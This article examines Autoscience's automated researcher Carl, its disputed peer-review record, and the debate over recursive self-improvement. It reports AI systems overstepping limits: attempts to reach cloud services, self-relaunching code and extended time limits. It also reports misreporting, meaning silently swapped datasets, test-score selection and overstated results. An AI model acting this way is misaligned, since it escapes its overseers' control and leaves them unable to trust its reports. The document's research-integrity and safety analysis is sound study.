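# Autoscience's Carl and the safety debate over automating AI research

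## What Carl did and how much of it was automated

Carl is an automated AI researcher built by the start-up Autoscience Institute. It uses language models to propose hypotheses in machine learning, run experiments and write up the results with little human help. On 3 March 2025 Autoscience announced that papers produced by Carl had passed peer review at workshops of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading conferences in the field. The company called this a first, but the Japanese company Sakana AI claims the same for its own system, the AI Scientist.

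The announcement bears on AI safety because it concerns AI research and development, the work of making better AI systems through ideas, code, experiments, training and evaluation. If AI systems could do that work, they might improve AI systems that then make further improvements, a process called recursive self-improvement. Safety writers have debated this prospect for automated researchers in general, usually with the AI Scientist as their example, and have written little about Carl by name. Most public information about Carl comes from its maker, or from journalists and academics who relied on the maker's account.

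In peer review, a conference asks other researchers to read a paper and recommend whether to accept it. In double-blind review, authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. An organiser may then weigh the reviews and make the decision, which is called meta-review. Workshop papers are accepted at a smaller meeting attached to a conference, usually by a lower standard than the main conference's. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) puts typical acceptance rates at 20–30% for the main conferences and 60–70% for workshops like the one Sakana entered.

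### How Carl works

Autoscience's founder and chief executive, Eliot Cowan, had worked on machine learning at MIT and at X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects. In *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*, Buntz (2025) reports that Carl began as a way to save Cowan time on several final projects for machine learning seminars. Cowan found the work repetitive and wrote software to see how well a language model could come up with ideas, read the literature, implement an idea and write the paper. One project went much faster as a result, and Cowan concluded that AI systems were close to automating AI research.

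AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025) describes three stages in the version of Carl that Autoscience announced. Carl first processes published papers, identifies possible directions and generates hypotheses. It then writes code to test a hypothesis and turns the resulting data into figures. Finally, it compiles the findings into a paper. Systems of this kind combine several large language models, and Carl used some of OpenAI's.

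Autoscience also placed limits on Carl. Cowan told the magazine Undark, for *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), that Carl's built-in standards include preventing plagiarism and false attribution, making results easier to reproduce, and using no human subjects or sensitive data. He told Buntz that it is "a very common thing" for the company's models to try to connect to cloud computing services or collect their own data, and that Autoscience had completely blocked Carl from doing so in these experiments. He made this remark in passing in an interview, without logs or counts to support it, so it is unclear how often such attempts happened or what prompted them.

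### What people did

Autoscience disclosed a fair amount of human work, which AI News lists. At certain points in a project, people told Carl whether to continue or stop. Staff corrected and formatted the citations by hand. Some of the newer OpenAI models that Carl used had no API, so staff copied the outputs across manually. The company expected this step to become unnecessary once APIs were available. For the first paper, people also helped write the related work section and polish the language. Autoscience says that updates to Carl made that help unnecessary for the later submissions.

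Before submission, the team reviewed every line of Carl's code and reran the experiments to see whether the results held. It searched for earlier work that might contain Carl's ideas and checked for plagiarism and faulty citations. Researchers from institutions including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley also examined the work at a hackathon, and the company describes their review as independent verification.

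Copying text between two windows is clerical work, but the stop signals matter more. Autoscience says they were meant to avoid wasting computing resources and did not influence the specifics of the research. That may well be true of the content of any one paper, but a person who ends unpromising projects still chooses which papers get written. If staff stopped one project in ten, the finished papers are a fair sample of what Carl produces, but if they stopped nine in ten, the papers owe a good deal to human judgment. AI News doesn't report how many projects were stopped or how many papers failed the checks. Without those numbers, we can't separate Carl's ability from its supervisors' judgment in the acceptance record.

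### The papers

Autoscience submitted four papers, and the workshops accepted three. AI News says they were in ICLR's Tiny Papers track. Undark reports that the reviewers did not know an AI system had produced the papers.

The company then withdrew the papers, saying that conference organisers needed time to write rules for such work. It argued that legitimate results belong in the public record wherever they come from, and that readers should be able to tell work generated purely by AI from work by people. Its test was somewhat at odds with the second principle, because the reviewers could not tell. Sakana AI had the organisers' agreement for its own experiment, and reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system. Autoscience said it would propose a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference, for papers by autonomous research systems.

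By late April, an improved version of Carl had generated a full-length paper based on an idea from the first submissions, and another ICLR 2025 workshop track had accepted it. Autoscience says people made only minor edits, to citations and formatting.

The paper, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, is about how language models refuse requests. A language model produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each token it computes hidden states, long lists of numbers that carry the intermediate results of the computation. The study took the hidden states at the very first token of the reply and asked whether they already reveal if the model is going to refuse. Its instrument was a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal numbers, in this case a logistic regression. Such a probe multiplies each number in the hidden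 state h by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe's predictions were right on 93.1% of test examples held out from its training. A probe can show that the hidden states contain information, but not that the model uses it, so the study also included interventions. Changing the initial hidden states could flip the model's decision between refusing and complying. This is the stronger finding because it shows that the early states affect the model's behaviour. The 93.1% is difficult to judge from the abstract, which omits the share of refusals in the test set. If nine in ten requests ended in refusal, always predicting refusal would be right 90% of the time.

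Still, this is recognisable machine learning research, with a question, a measurement and a causal test, on a subject safety researchers care about.

### How far the automation went

How far Carl automated research depends on whether "research" means writing a paper, conducting a single study or running a research programme. In a research programme, someone has to pick the questions, build each study on the last and abandon unproductive lines of work.

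Carl came close to writing its papers without human help. Autoscience says the later ones needed human work only on citations and formatting. These are small jobs, but a citation is also a factual claim about who found what, and staff were still responsible for getting it right.

Autoscience presented Carl as largely independent, and Cowan spoke of "legitimate, end-to-end AI-generated research". But in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University rated Carl as semi-automated, with human feedback, in hypothesis generation, experiment execution and paper writing. They found that it had no function for reviewing papers, the fourth area in their comparison of seven systems. They rated both versions of Sakana's AI Scientist as fully automated in the first three areas. Luo and colleagues write that human oversight is integral to Carl,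 because experts must verify its output after ideation, experimentation and presentation before the work can go further.

This disagreement is more about description than fact. Luo and colleagues did not test Carl, whose code is not public. The only source they cite for it is Autoscience's own announcement, which also supports the description of Carl as nearly autonomous. They describe a checkpoint at which an expert verifies the output, where the company describes a signal to save computing time. Their reading seems safer, because someone who can end a project after seeing its hypothesis or results has control over the study, whatever the reason for stopping it. But "semi-automated" could suggest that people shared in the thinking, and nothing in the disclosures indicates that they supplied the hypotheses or designed the experiments. Carl appears to have done the intellectual work of a short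 study, supervised by people who could veto it. In April 2025, Cowan said the company was "focused on achieving full autonomy", which implies that it had not yet done so.

There is little evidence that Carl carried out a research programme. It had one element of a programme, building on earlier results: the full-length paper grew out of an earlier one, and Cowan told Buntz that Autoscience was feeding the results of its internal studies back into the literature Carl draws on. But Cowan also said that people were better at long-term planning, which language models then struggled with, and that the sensible first step was to combine human strategy with a model's capacity to process the literature. Buntz does not report whether it was Carl or its makers who decided that the refusal idea deserved a second paper, a decision that is a large part of the work in a programme.

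### Who was first

Autoscience announced its result on 3 March 2025. Less than two weeks later, *Sakana AI claims first fully AI-generated paper passes peer review at top* (Buntz, 2025) covered Sakana's announcement that a paper by the AI Scientist was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review at an ICLR workshop. Two days after publication, the editor added a note that Autoscience claimed to have reached a similar milestone earlier.

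Sakana AI answers the rival claim in a footnote that refers only to "another group", though the details match Carl. The company says people wrote the related-work section, polished the language and edited citations and formatting in the other group's papers, whereas nobody altered a word of Sakana's. It adds that the Tiny Papers track has lower requirements than most ICLR workshops, and that reviewers on average recommended rejecting the group's papers, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted them anyway. Sakana's paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the threshold for acceptance.

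Buntz reports three points that Autoscience made in comparing Carl's papers with Sakana's. Workshops accepted three of Carl's four papers but only one of Sakana's three. Carl's papers went through meta-review, whereas Sakana withdrew its paper before that step. Autoscience also said that it had used standard workshops, while Sakana had gone to a niche venue for negative results. This last point is weak for Carl's original three papers if they were in the Tiny Papers track, as AI News and Sakana both say. It fits Carl's full-length paper better, but that paper came after Sakana's announcement.

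So each company is first at something slightly different. Autoscience announced before Sakana that a conference workshop had accepted papers produced mainly by an AI system. Sakana has the better claim to the first paper that scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold with no human edits, although its staff chose which three papers to submit and a meta-reviewer could in theory still have rejected the successful one. Neither company has dropped its claim, and in a March 2026 press release Autoscience still described its laboratory as the first AI system to produce a peer-reviewed research paper.

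### Mira, Kaggle and new funding

That press release announced $14 million in seed funding, led by the investment firm General Catalyst with Toyota Ventures, Perplexity Fund, MaC Ventures and S32. By then the company had shifted its emphasis from papers to products. Buntz (2026), in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, describes a second system, Mira, which takes research ideas and builds them into the machine learning models that a customer already runs. Cowan reasoned that once a system can do research on its own, ideas become plentiful and the hard part is implementing them.

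The company also reported a silver medal in Santa 2025, a contest with 3,300 teams on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Silver on Kaggle goes to a band of high-placed teams, not to the runner-up. Autoscience says that no fully autonomous system had placed in a live, featured Kaggle competition before. The medal is in one respect cleaner evidence than a workshop acceptance, because entries are ranked by a numerical score rather than by reviewers' taste. But the company itemised what people did for Carl's papers, and neither the press release nor Buntz gives a similar list for the contest, so the claim of full autonomy there rests only on the company's word.

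Cowan told Buntz that Autoscience had found it useful to run a hundred of its systems independently on the same goal and keep the best result. The method suits problems where results can be ranked by a score, and the company's intended customers have such problems. Autoscience plans to run hundreds of automated researchers for a select group of large companies, starting in finance, manufacturing and fraud detection. These researchers would improve specialised models, which are very different from the large general-purpose systems at the centre of the safety debate, though Cowan also wants to apply the system to its own training.

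## Does passing peer review show progress in research?

Carl's acceptances are evidence of progress in automating AI research only if three things are true: the papers passed blind review, passing review shows that the research is sound, and a system that can produce a sound workshop paper can also help make better AI systems. The safety debate is mostly about that last ability, for which the acceptances provide the least evidence.

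### Three acceptances out of four

Carl's reviewers did not know that they were reading an AI system's work, and the workshops accepted three of its four papers. How impressive that is depends on how readily the workshops accept papers in general. Suppose that each of four submissions has the same chance p of acceptance, independently of the others. The chance of at least three acceptances is then

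P = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

The term 4p³(1 − p) covers the four ways in which exactly one paper can fail, and p⁴ is the chance that all four succeed. If p is 70%, P is about 65%, so four average submissions would do at least as well as Carl's about two times in three. If p is 32%, P falls to about 10%. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives acceptance rates of 70% for the workshop that Sakana AI entered in 2025 and 32% for that year's main ICLR conference. AI News gives no rate for Carl's track, so the example is only illustrative. At a track that accepted 80% of papers, P would be about 82%.

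Sakana's result, one paper accepted out of three, is no more striking by this measure. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could surely do the same at a venue with a 70% acceptance rate.

The calculation assumes that the submitted papers are typical of what the system writes, which can be badly wrong if its makers choose the best ones. If a system produces an acceptable paper in one run out of five, and its makers run it five times and can recognise the best result, they have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of having an acceptable paper to submit. The system would then look about as good as the average author at a lenient workshop, even though it fails in four runs out of five.

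Sakana disclosed that it selected in this way. According to Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), the AI Scientist generated about forty ideas, and the team picked three. The system then carried out each idea several times from different random starting points, and the team submitted the best manuscript for each. They wanted to learn whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, which a single success can establish regardless of how many attempts failed. They left open how often it could do so. In the later paper, Yamada and colleagues add that without the filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find the good ones. Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, estimated for Scientific American that a paper takes about 15 hours and $140 to produce.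 At that price, generating many papers is cheap, and the judgment needed to choose well among them becomes scarce.

### Whether accepted papers are sound

The AI Scientist's accepted paper shows in unusual detail what reviewers catch, because the team published two of the reviews and its own audit. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", welcomes negative results. It received 43 submissions, including three from the AI Scientist. The one accepted scored 6, 7 and 6, which ranked it in roughly the top 45%.

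The successful paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The AI Scientist tried to encourage this in a neural network by penalising large changes in the network's representation from one step of the input to the next. It tested the penalty on synthetic arithmetic expressions and found that it did not help and sometimes did harm. The reviewers liked the clear account of a failed idea but wanted a better explanation of why it should have worked.

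Yamada and colleagues found more serious problems when they examined the code. The training and test data overlapped by about 57%. A test set should contain examples that the network has not seen, since the network may otherwise score well from memory. The overlap is especially damaging in a paper about handling new combinations. It might even have caused the negative result, because a penalty that helps with unfamiliar expressions can do little to improve scores on familiar ones.

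The paper also had a figure that contradicted its claims. The penalty applied to the network's input embeddings (the numbers that represent each symbol before the network processes it), but the paper described the method so unclearly that readers could think the penalty applied to the hidden states. The reviewer who gave the 7 described it that way. Another reviewer, who gave a 6, chose a confidence rating for reviewers who had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper. The team still judged the paper technically sound and a borderline acceptance for a workshop, but thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

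Conferences do not ask reviewers for this kind of audit. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. A single acceptance is also a noisy measurement, even when people wrote the paper. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees reached different verdicts on roughly one paper in four, which implies that a second round of reviewing would have turned down around half of the papers that got in.

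Luo and colleagues looked for flaws that a careful reader might miss. They tested the AI Scientist-v2, the version that Sakana entered at ICLR, and Agent Laboratory, a research assistant built by the chip company AMD with Johns Hopkins University. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes into two classes by a hidden rule, so that neither system would have seen it in training. In one experiment they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a valid method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 reported 97% or more in four of its twenty runs.

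Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the data they were given with a smaller sample or with data they had generated themselves. They did not always disclose this in the finished papers. In one case, the reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was faster training or prototyping. This looks more like corner-cutting than an attempt to deceive, but it makes the reported accuracy meaningless.

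The team also studied how the systems choose which results to take forward. Researchers should not use test scores to make this choice, because picking a winner by its test score makes the method look better than it is. The team gave each system five candidate studies, ranked by performance on the training data and on validation data, which researchers set aside for comparing methods. They then reversed the test scores, so that the worst candidate had the best one. The AI Scientist-v2 never picked the worst candidate when the test scores agreed with the ranking, but it did in 49% of trials after the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. But Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately reported only the measure that made its results look best.

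Finally, they tested whether a language model could detect such flaws. It judged 200 projects for each of four kinds of flaw, half of them with the flaw. When it had only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the flaw. The test did not measure how well human reviewers would do, and the team had planted some of the flaws by hand. But a human reader can't see an undisclosed change of dataset in the paper either. Nihar Shah, one of the researchers, told Undark that journals and conferences should therefore audit the logs and code behind AI-generated research.

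Luo and colleagues did not run these tests on Carl. Autoscience's own checks partly make up for this, since reading every line of code can expose an overlap between training and test data. Rerunning the experiments helps less, because a flawed experiment will usually give the same flawed result again.

### Consent and reviewers' time

Audits would take more of reviewers' time, and conference reviewers are generally unpaid volunteers. A company that submits AI-generated papers without telling reviewers gets experts to test its product without their agreement. Cowan told Buntz that peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building" and also contributes to the scientific community.

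Sakana's experiment shows that asking permission first was feasible. The company obtained permission from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers, and approval from an ethics board at the University of British Columbia. Reviewers could decline to review papers that might be AI-generated. Sakana AI says it settled on three submissions after talking to the organisers, to avoid overburdening reviewers, and that everyone agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that was accepted. Warning the reviewers may have changed how they read every paper, but this scientific drawback seems small because they still did not know which papers came from the AI Scientist.

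Autoscience replied that results which meet scientific standards should count, whoever or whatever produced them. This is a good answer to anyone who would reject sound work because of its origin, but it does little to answer the complaint about labour, because someone has to check whether the work meets those standards. Cowan told Buntz that Autoscience sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read, and that he had not yet seen a fully automated review system he trusted.

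Other researchers worry about the volume of AI-generated papers. Luo and colleagues warn that the publicised acceptances encourage unscrupulous researchers to flood conferences with such papers under their own names. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that AI-written papers would probably make things "much worse". Sui said the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers, but organisers usually have no reliable way to detect them. ICLR's 2026 policy requires authors to disclose their use of language models and take responsibility for the output. Without reliable detection, such rules mostly affect people who would have been honest anyway. If submissions keep growing faster than the supply of reviewers, each paper will get less scrutiny, and an acceptance will be weaker evidence than it was in 2025.

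### From a workshop paper to better AI

Even a sound workshop paper may contribute very little to AI. Optimists reply that the trend in quality matters more than the quality of the first papers. In their March 2026 Nature study of the AI Scientist, Yamada and colleagues found that the system produced better papers when it used newer language models or more computing power per paper. They argue that once something begins to work in machine learning, even with clear flaws, it often becomes surprisingly capable within a few years.

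The trend is based on scores from the team's own Automated Reviewer, a language model that writes five reviews of a paper and then makes a decision. The team checked it against ICLR's decisions on 2025 papers, which were too recent to have been in its training data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. But it accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the corresponding figure for the human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment was 17%. Because it is this lenient, a rising score could reflect better research or just more convincing papers. Even by this standard, the recent models' papers only approached the borderline for a workshop.

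*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) describes a similar result. A coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as favourable or borderline for workshops but below main-conference standard, with low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions.

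Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Instead of using blind review or automated grading, they asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the agent's work. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data that no longer resemble its training data. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and further credits for experiments.

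It did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

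The problem was the agent's research judgment. It began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those the original authors had started from, but abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets. In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other, it tried a few signals inside the model that didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which the grader called "a huge leap". Many of the graders' objections had already appeared in the agent's own automated reviews. The agent responded to those reviews by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, although it needed to rethink the study. It finished both projects with more than half of its language-model budget unspent.

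Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work and had their own preferred answers to the questions. A run with a different model and different software on one of the questions produced much the same failures, so a quirk of the set-up is a less likely explanation. The graders also judged the papers by the standard of a top conference, so the result is compatible with Carl's workshop acceptances. But it undermines the inference from those acceptances to an ability to do independent research that advances the field.

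A test by the research group Epoch AI bears even more directly on the safety question, because AI systems had to invent a better way to train AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared the systems' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The systems had never seen the paper describing it. Even with thousands of dollars of computing time, the best effort achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. In the full report, which has the same title, Owen (2026) gives that figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both models overstated their results, a serious fault if reviewers see only the write-up. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, and they already knew of it, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability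 to invent.

### Why mathematics moved faster

By early December 2026, AI systems had gone far beyond workshop standard in mathematics. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Aaronson also reports the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof introduces a completely new construction. GeekRadar (December 2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, that December. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous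 six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

These results make it hard to argue that AI systems fail at research because they cannot have original ideas. A more plausible explanation is that they do better in mathematics because proofs can be checked. The Unique Games proof came with a formal version for Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, and the main Poincaré result has a Lean proof too. A system can fail thousands of times, and one correct proof still settles the matter. Selection therefore does no harm when the check is reliable, though it makes Carl's acceptance record hard to interpret. The famous problems had also already been posed, and mathematicians agreed on what would count as a solution. No program can verify that a question is worth asking or that a null result on a small dataset means nothing.

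Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, though, because Epoch AI's test had a clear numerical target and the systems still fell far short of it. One likely reason is that a system can test a step in a proof with very little computation, while testing a training method requires training a model. The comparison is also uneven, because some of the mathematics came from unreleased models, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested publicly released models, and newer models have since replaced some of those.

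Much of AI research does have a test that is practical to run. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving a known score. If most of it depends on improving known scores, AI systems could speed up AI development considerably without writing a paper that a good conference would accept.

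## From automated research to recursive self-improvement

Autoscience wanted Carl to do more than write workshop papers. In April 2025 its founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that the company wanted to condense ten years of AI research into one. It planned to first make its system fully autonomous and then run perhaps hundreds of thousands of automated researchers, building on one another's work. In March 2026 he told Buntz that the system was "designed to enable recursive self-improvement of AI models", and that Autoscience planned to use it to improve its own training.

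These are the ambitions of a founder who needs to persuade investors, and neither interview offers evidence that such a loop has started. Carl also relied at least partly on OpenAI's language models. A discovery by Carl can improve those models only if OpenAI adopts it. The debate about recursive self-improvement is mostly about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose models (often called frontier models), because they can use each new model to help build the next.

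### What safety writers made of such systems

Safety writers seem to have written almost nothing about Carl, and it is very hard to find anyone worried about recursive self-improvement who discusses it by name. Luo and colleagues included it in their comparison of research systems, but they were studying research integrity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) and *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) both cite Sakana AI's system as their early example of automated research that passed peer review.

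The AI Scientist had caused alarm before Autoscience announced Carl. Sakana AI's 2024 paper on the first version described several odd runs. In one, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the processes multiplied until someone intervened. In another, it filled nearly a terabyte with saved copies of a network in training. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) took these incidents as a toy example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and freedom from restrictions. Mowshowitz welcomed the example because it was harmless and foreshadowed real problems.

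Readers disputed this interpretation. One found no instruction in the released code against changing the time limit. A screenshot suggested that the limit was part of the experiment script, which the system was supposed to edit, so the relaunching looked like the result of misreading an ambiguous prompt. This reader could not be certain, because the screenshots didn't match the released code, but the explanation is more specific than Mowshowitz's and doesn't assume that the system had a drive for resources. Another commenter compared the system to a junior engineer who makes a failing test pass without understanding its purpose, but added that breaking out of limits through confusion is still misaligned behaviour. Cowan remarked that Autoscience's models often tried to connect to cloud computing, which could also reflect either a drive for resources or confusion.

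Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether middling papers contribute to progress. Mowshowitz thought they mostly have negative value, except as practice for people who go on to write better ones. A commenter with a decade's experience in or around machine learning replied that most of the field's gains came from many small improvements added together. If so, systems like Carl could speed up progress without producing a major idea, provided their results are sound.

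Some of the AI Scientist's developers share the worry. Jeff Clune co-wrote Chan and colleagues' warning and also co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he argues that the benefits probably outweigh the dangers, that the same methods can find and fix flaws in models, and that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should take part. The last reason is partly self-fulfilling, since every capable group that acts on it brings the technology closer.

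### The argument for an intelligence explosion

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. Chan and colleagues focus on a software-only version, in which algorithms, data and code improve while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Developers can use better software in research almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years.

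The argument rests on four claims. First, AI systems will be able to do all of AI research. Second, their labour will speed up progress despite limited computing power. Third, each gain will lead to a further gain large enough to keep the process going. Fourth, people will be unable to oversee research at that pace, which makes the explosion so dangerous.

### Doing the whole job

Much of the evidence that AI systems could take over the job comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that trend continued, the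 horizon would pass 170 hours, about a month of full-time work, in under ten months.

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the date of any milestone by only about four months.

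A stronger objection is that research involves more than long tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues observed poor research judgment, and Epoch AI's test subjects failed to match a human training method.

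Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, explain what such a weakness would mean for the pace of progress. Their report describes a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. One model that participants discussed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

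1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did 80% of the work instantly, research would go only five times faster, because people would still take just as long to do the remaining 20%. In a second model, the "expanding pie", people keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires but AI can't yet do.

Believers in an explosion reply that the remaining share is shrinking quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development completed by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in the spring of 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it is rough, and the company has an interest in the result. If that 26% of the work took no time and AI didn't help with the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times. But Anthropic's models do help with the rest, and the rapid growth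 of the 26% share gives little indication of where it will stop.

Chan and colleagues add that AI research may be easier to automate than most jobs because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies with unmatched data on their own work. These are good reasons to expect automation to go further, but they don't show that it will extend to choosing research questions, where success is slow to appear and hard to measure.

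The measurements by METR and Anthropic concern frontier models, not Carl directly. But systems like Carl can become more capable as the models they run on improve, without any work by their makers.

### More labour on the same computers

Once AI systems matched expert researchers, companies could run them in very large numbers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 to do a day's research. That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. Frontier companies employ thousands, and Cowan's figure is in the hundreds of thousands. Chan and colleagues' estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

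Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because many would duplicate each other's work. Autoscience's practice of giving a hundred systems the same goal and keeping the best result is a small example. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of ten averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a hundred about 2.5, so ten times the labour improves the best result by about one standard deviation.

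Computing power may be a harder limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues report an analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, which found that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Forethought replies in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that better algorithms have historically made experiments cheaper. But better algorithms also let developers train larger models for the same money, and the saving disappears if useful experiments must grow with those models. The dispute depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at the largest scale. They sometimes can, but nobody has published enough data to say how often.

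Estimates of the effect differ widely. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as it was then observing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagreed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026). It guessed roughly that the rate of progress would double if staff worked about five times faster, and would much more than double if they worked forty times faster.

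By November there was some evidence from inside Anthropic. Newsroom America reports that a METR study found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Outsiders can't properly check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

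Tom Davidson, who has modelled intelligence explosions at Forethought, took the doubling as given. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the doubling rules out the view that limited computing power would almost immediately stop extra labour from helping, but not the more plausible view that this limit arrives later. He therefore became much more confident that full automation is near, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. A company could automate all its research next year and speed up progress without causing an explosion.

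### Whether the gains compound

Whether progress keeps accelerating after full automation depends largely on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency means how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. If r is 2, doubling all the effort ever spent on the problem doubles efficiency twice.

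Suppose that computing power is fixed and AI does all the research, so that effort per month is proportional to efficiency. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but twice as many effective researchers are now doing it. The time it takes, relative to the previous doubling, is

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

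For r = 1.2 this is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. For r = 0.7 it is about 1.35, so each takes 35% longer. Chan and colleagues use a recent estimate of 4.5 months for a doubling of training efficiency. If the first doubling takes that long, the tenth takes about seven weeks when r = 1.2 and more than five years when r = 0.7. When r is exactly 1, growth is steadily exponential.

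Forethought concludes from the evidence that the feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate, which means an r above 1. Chan and colleagues draw on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above 1, so the other two allow for a slowdown.

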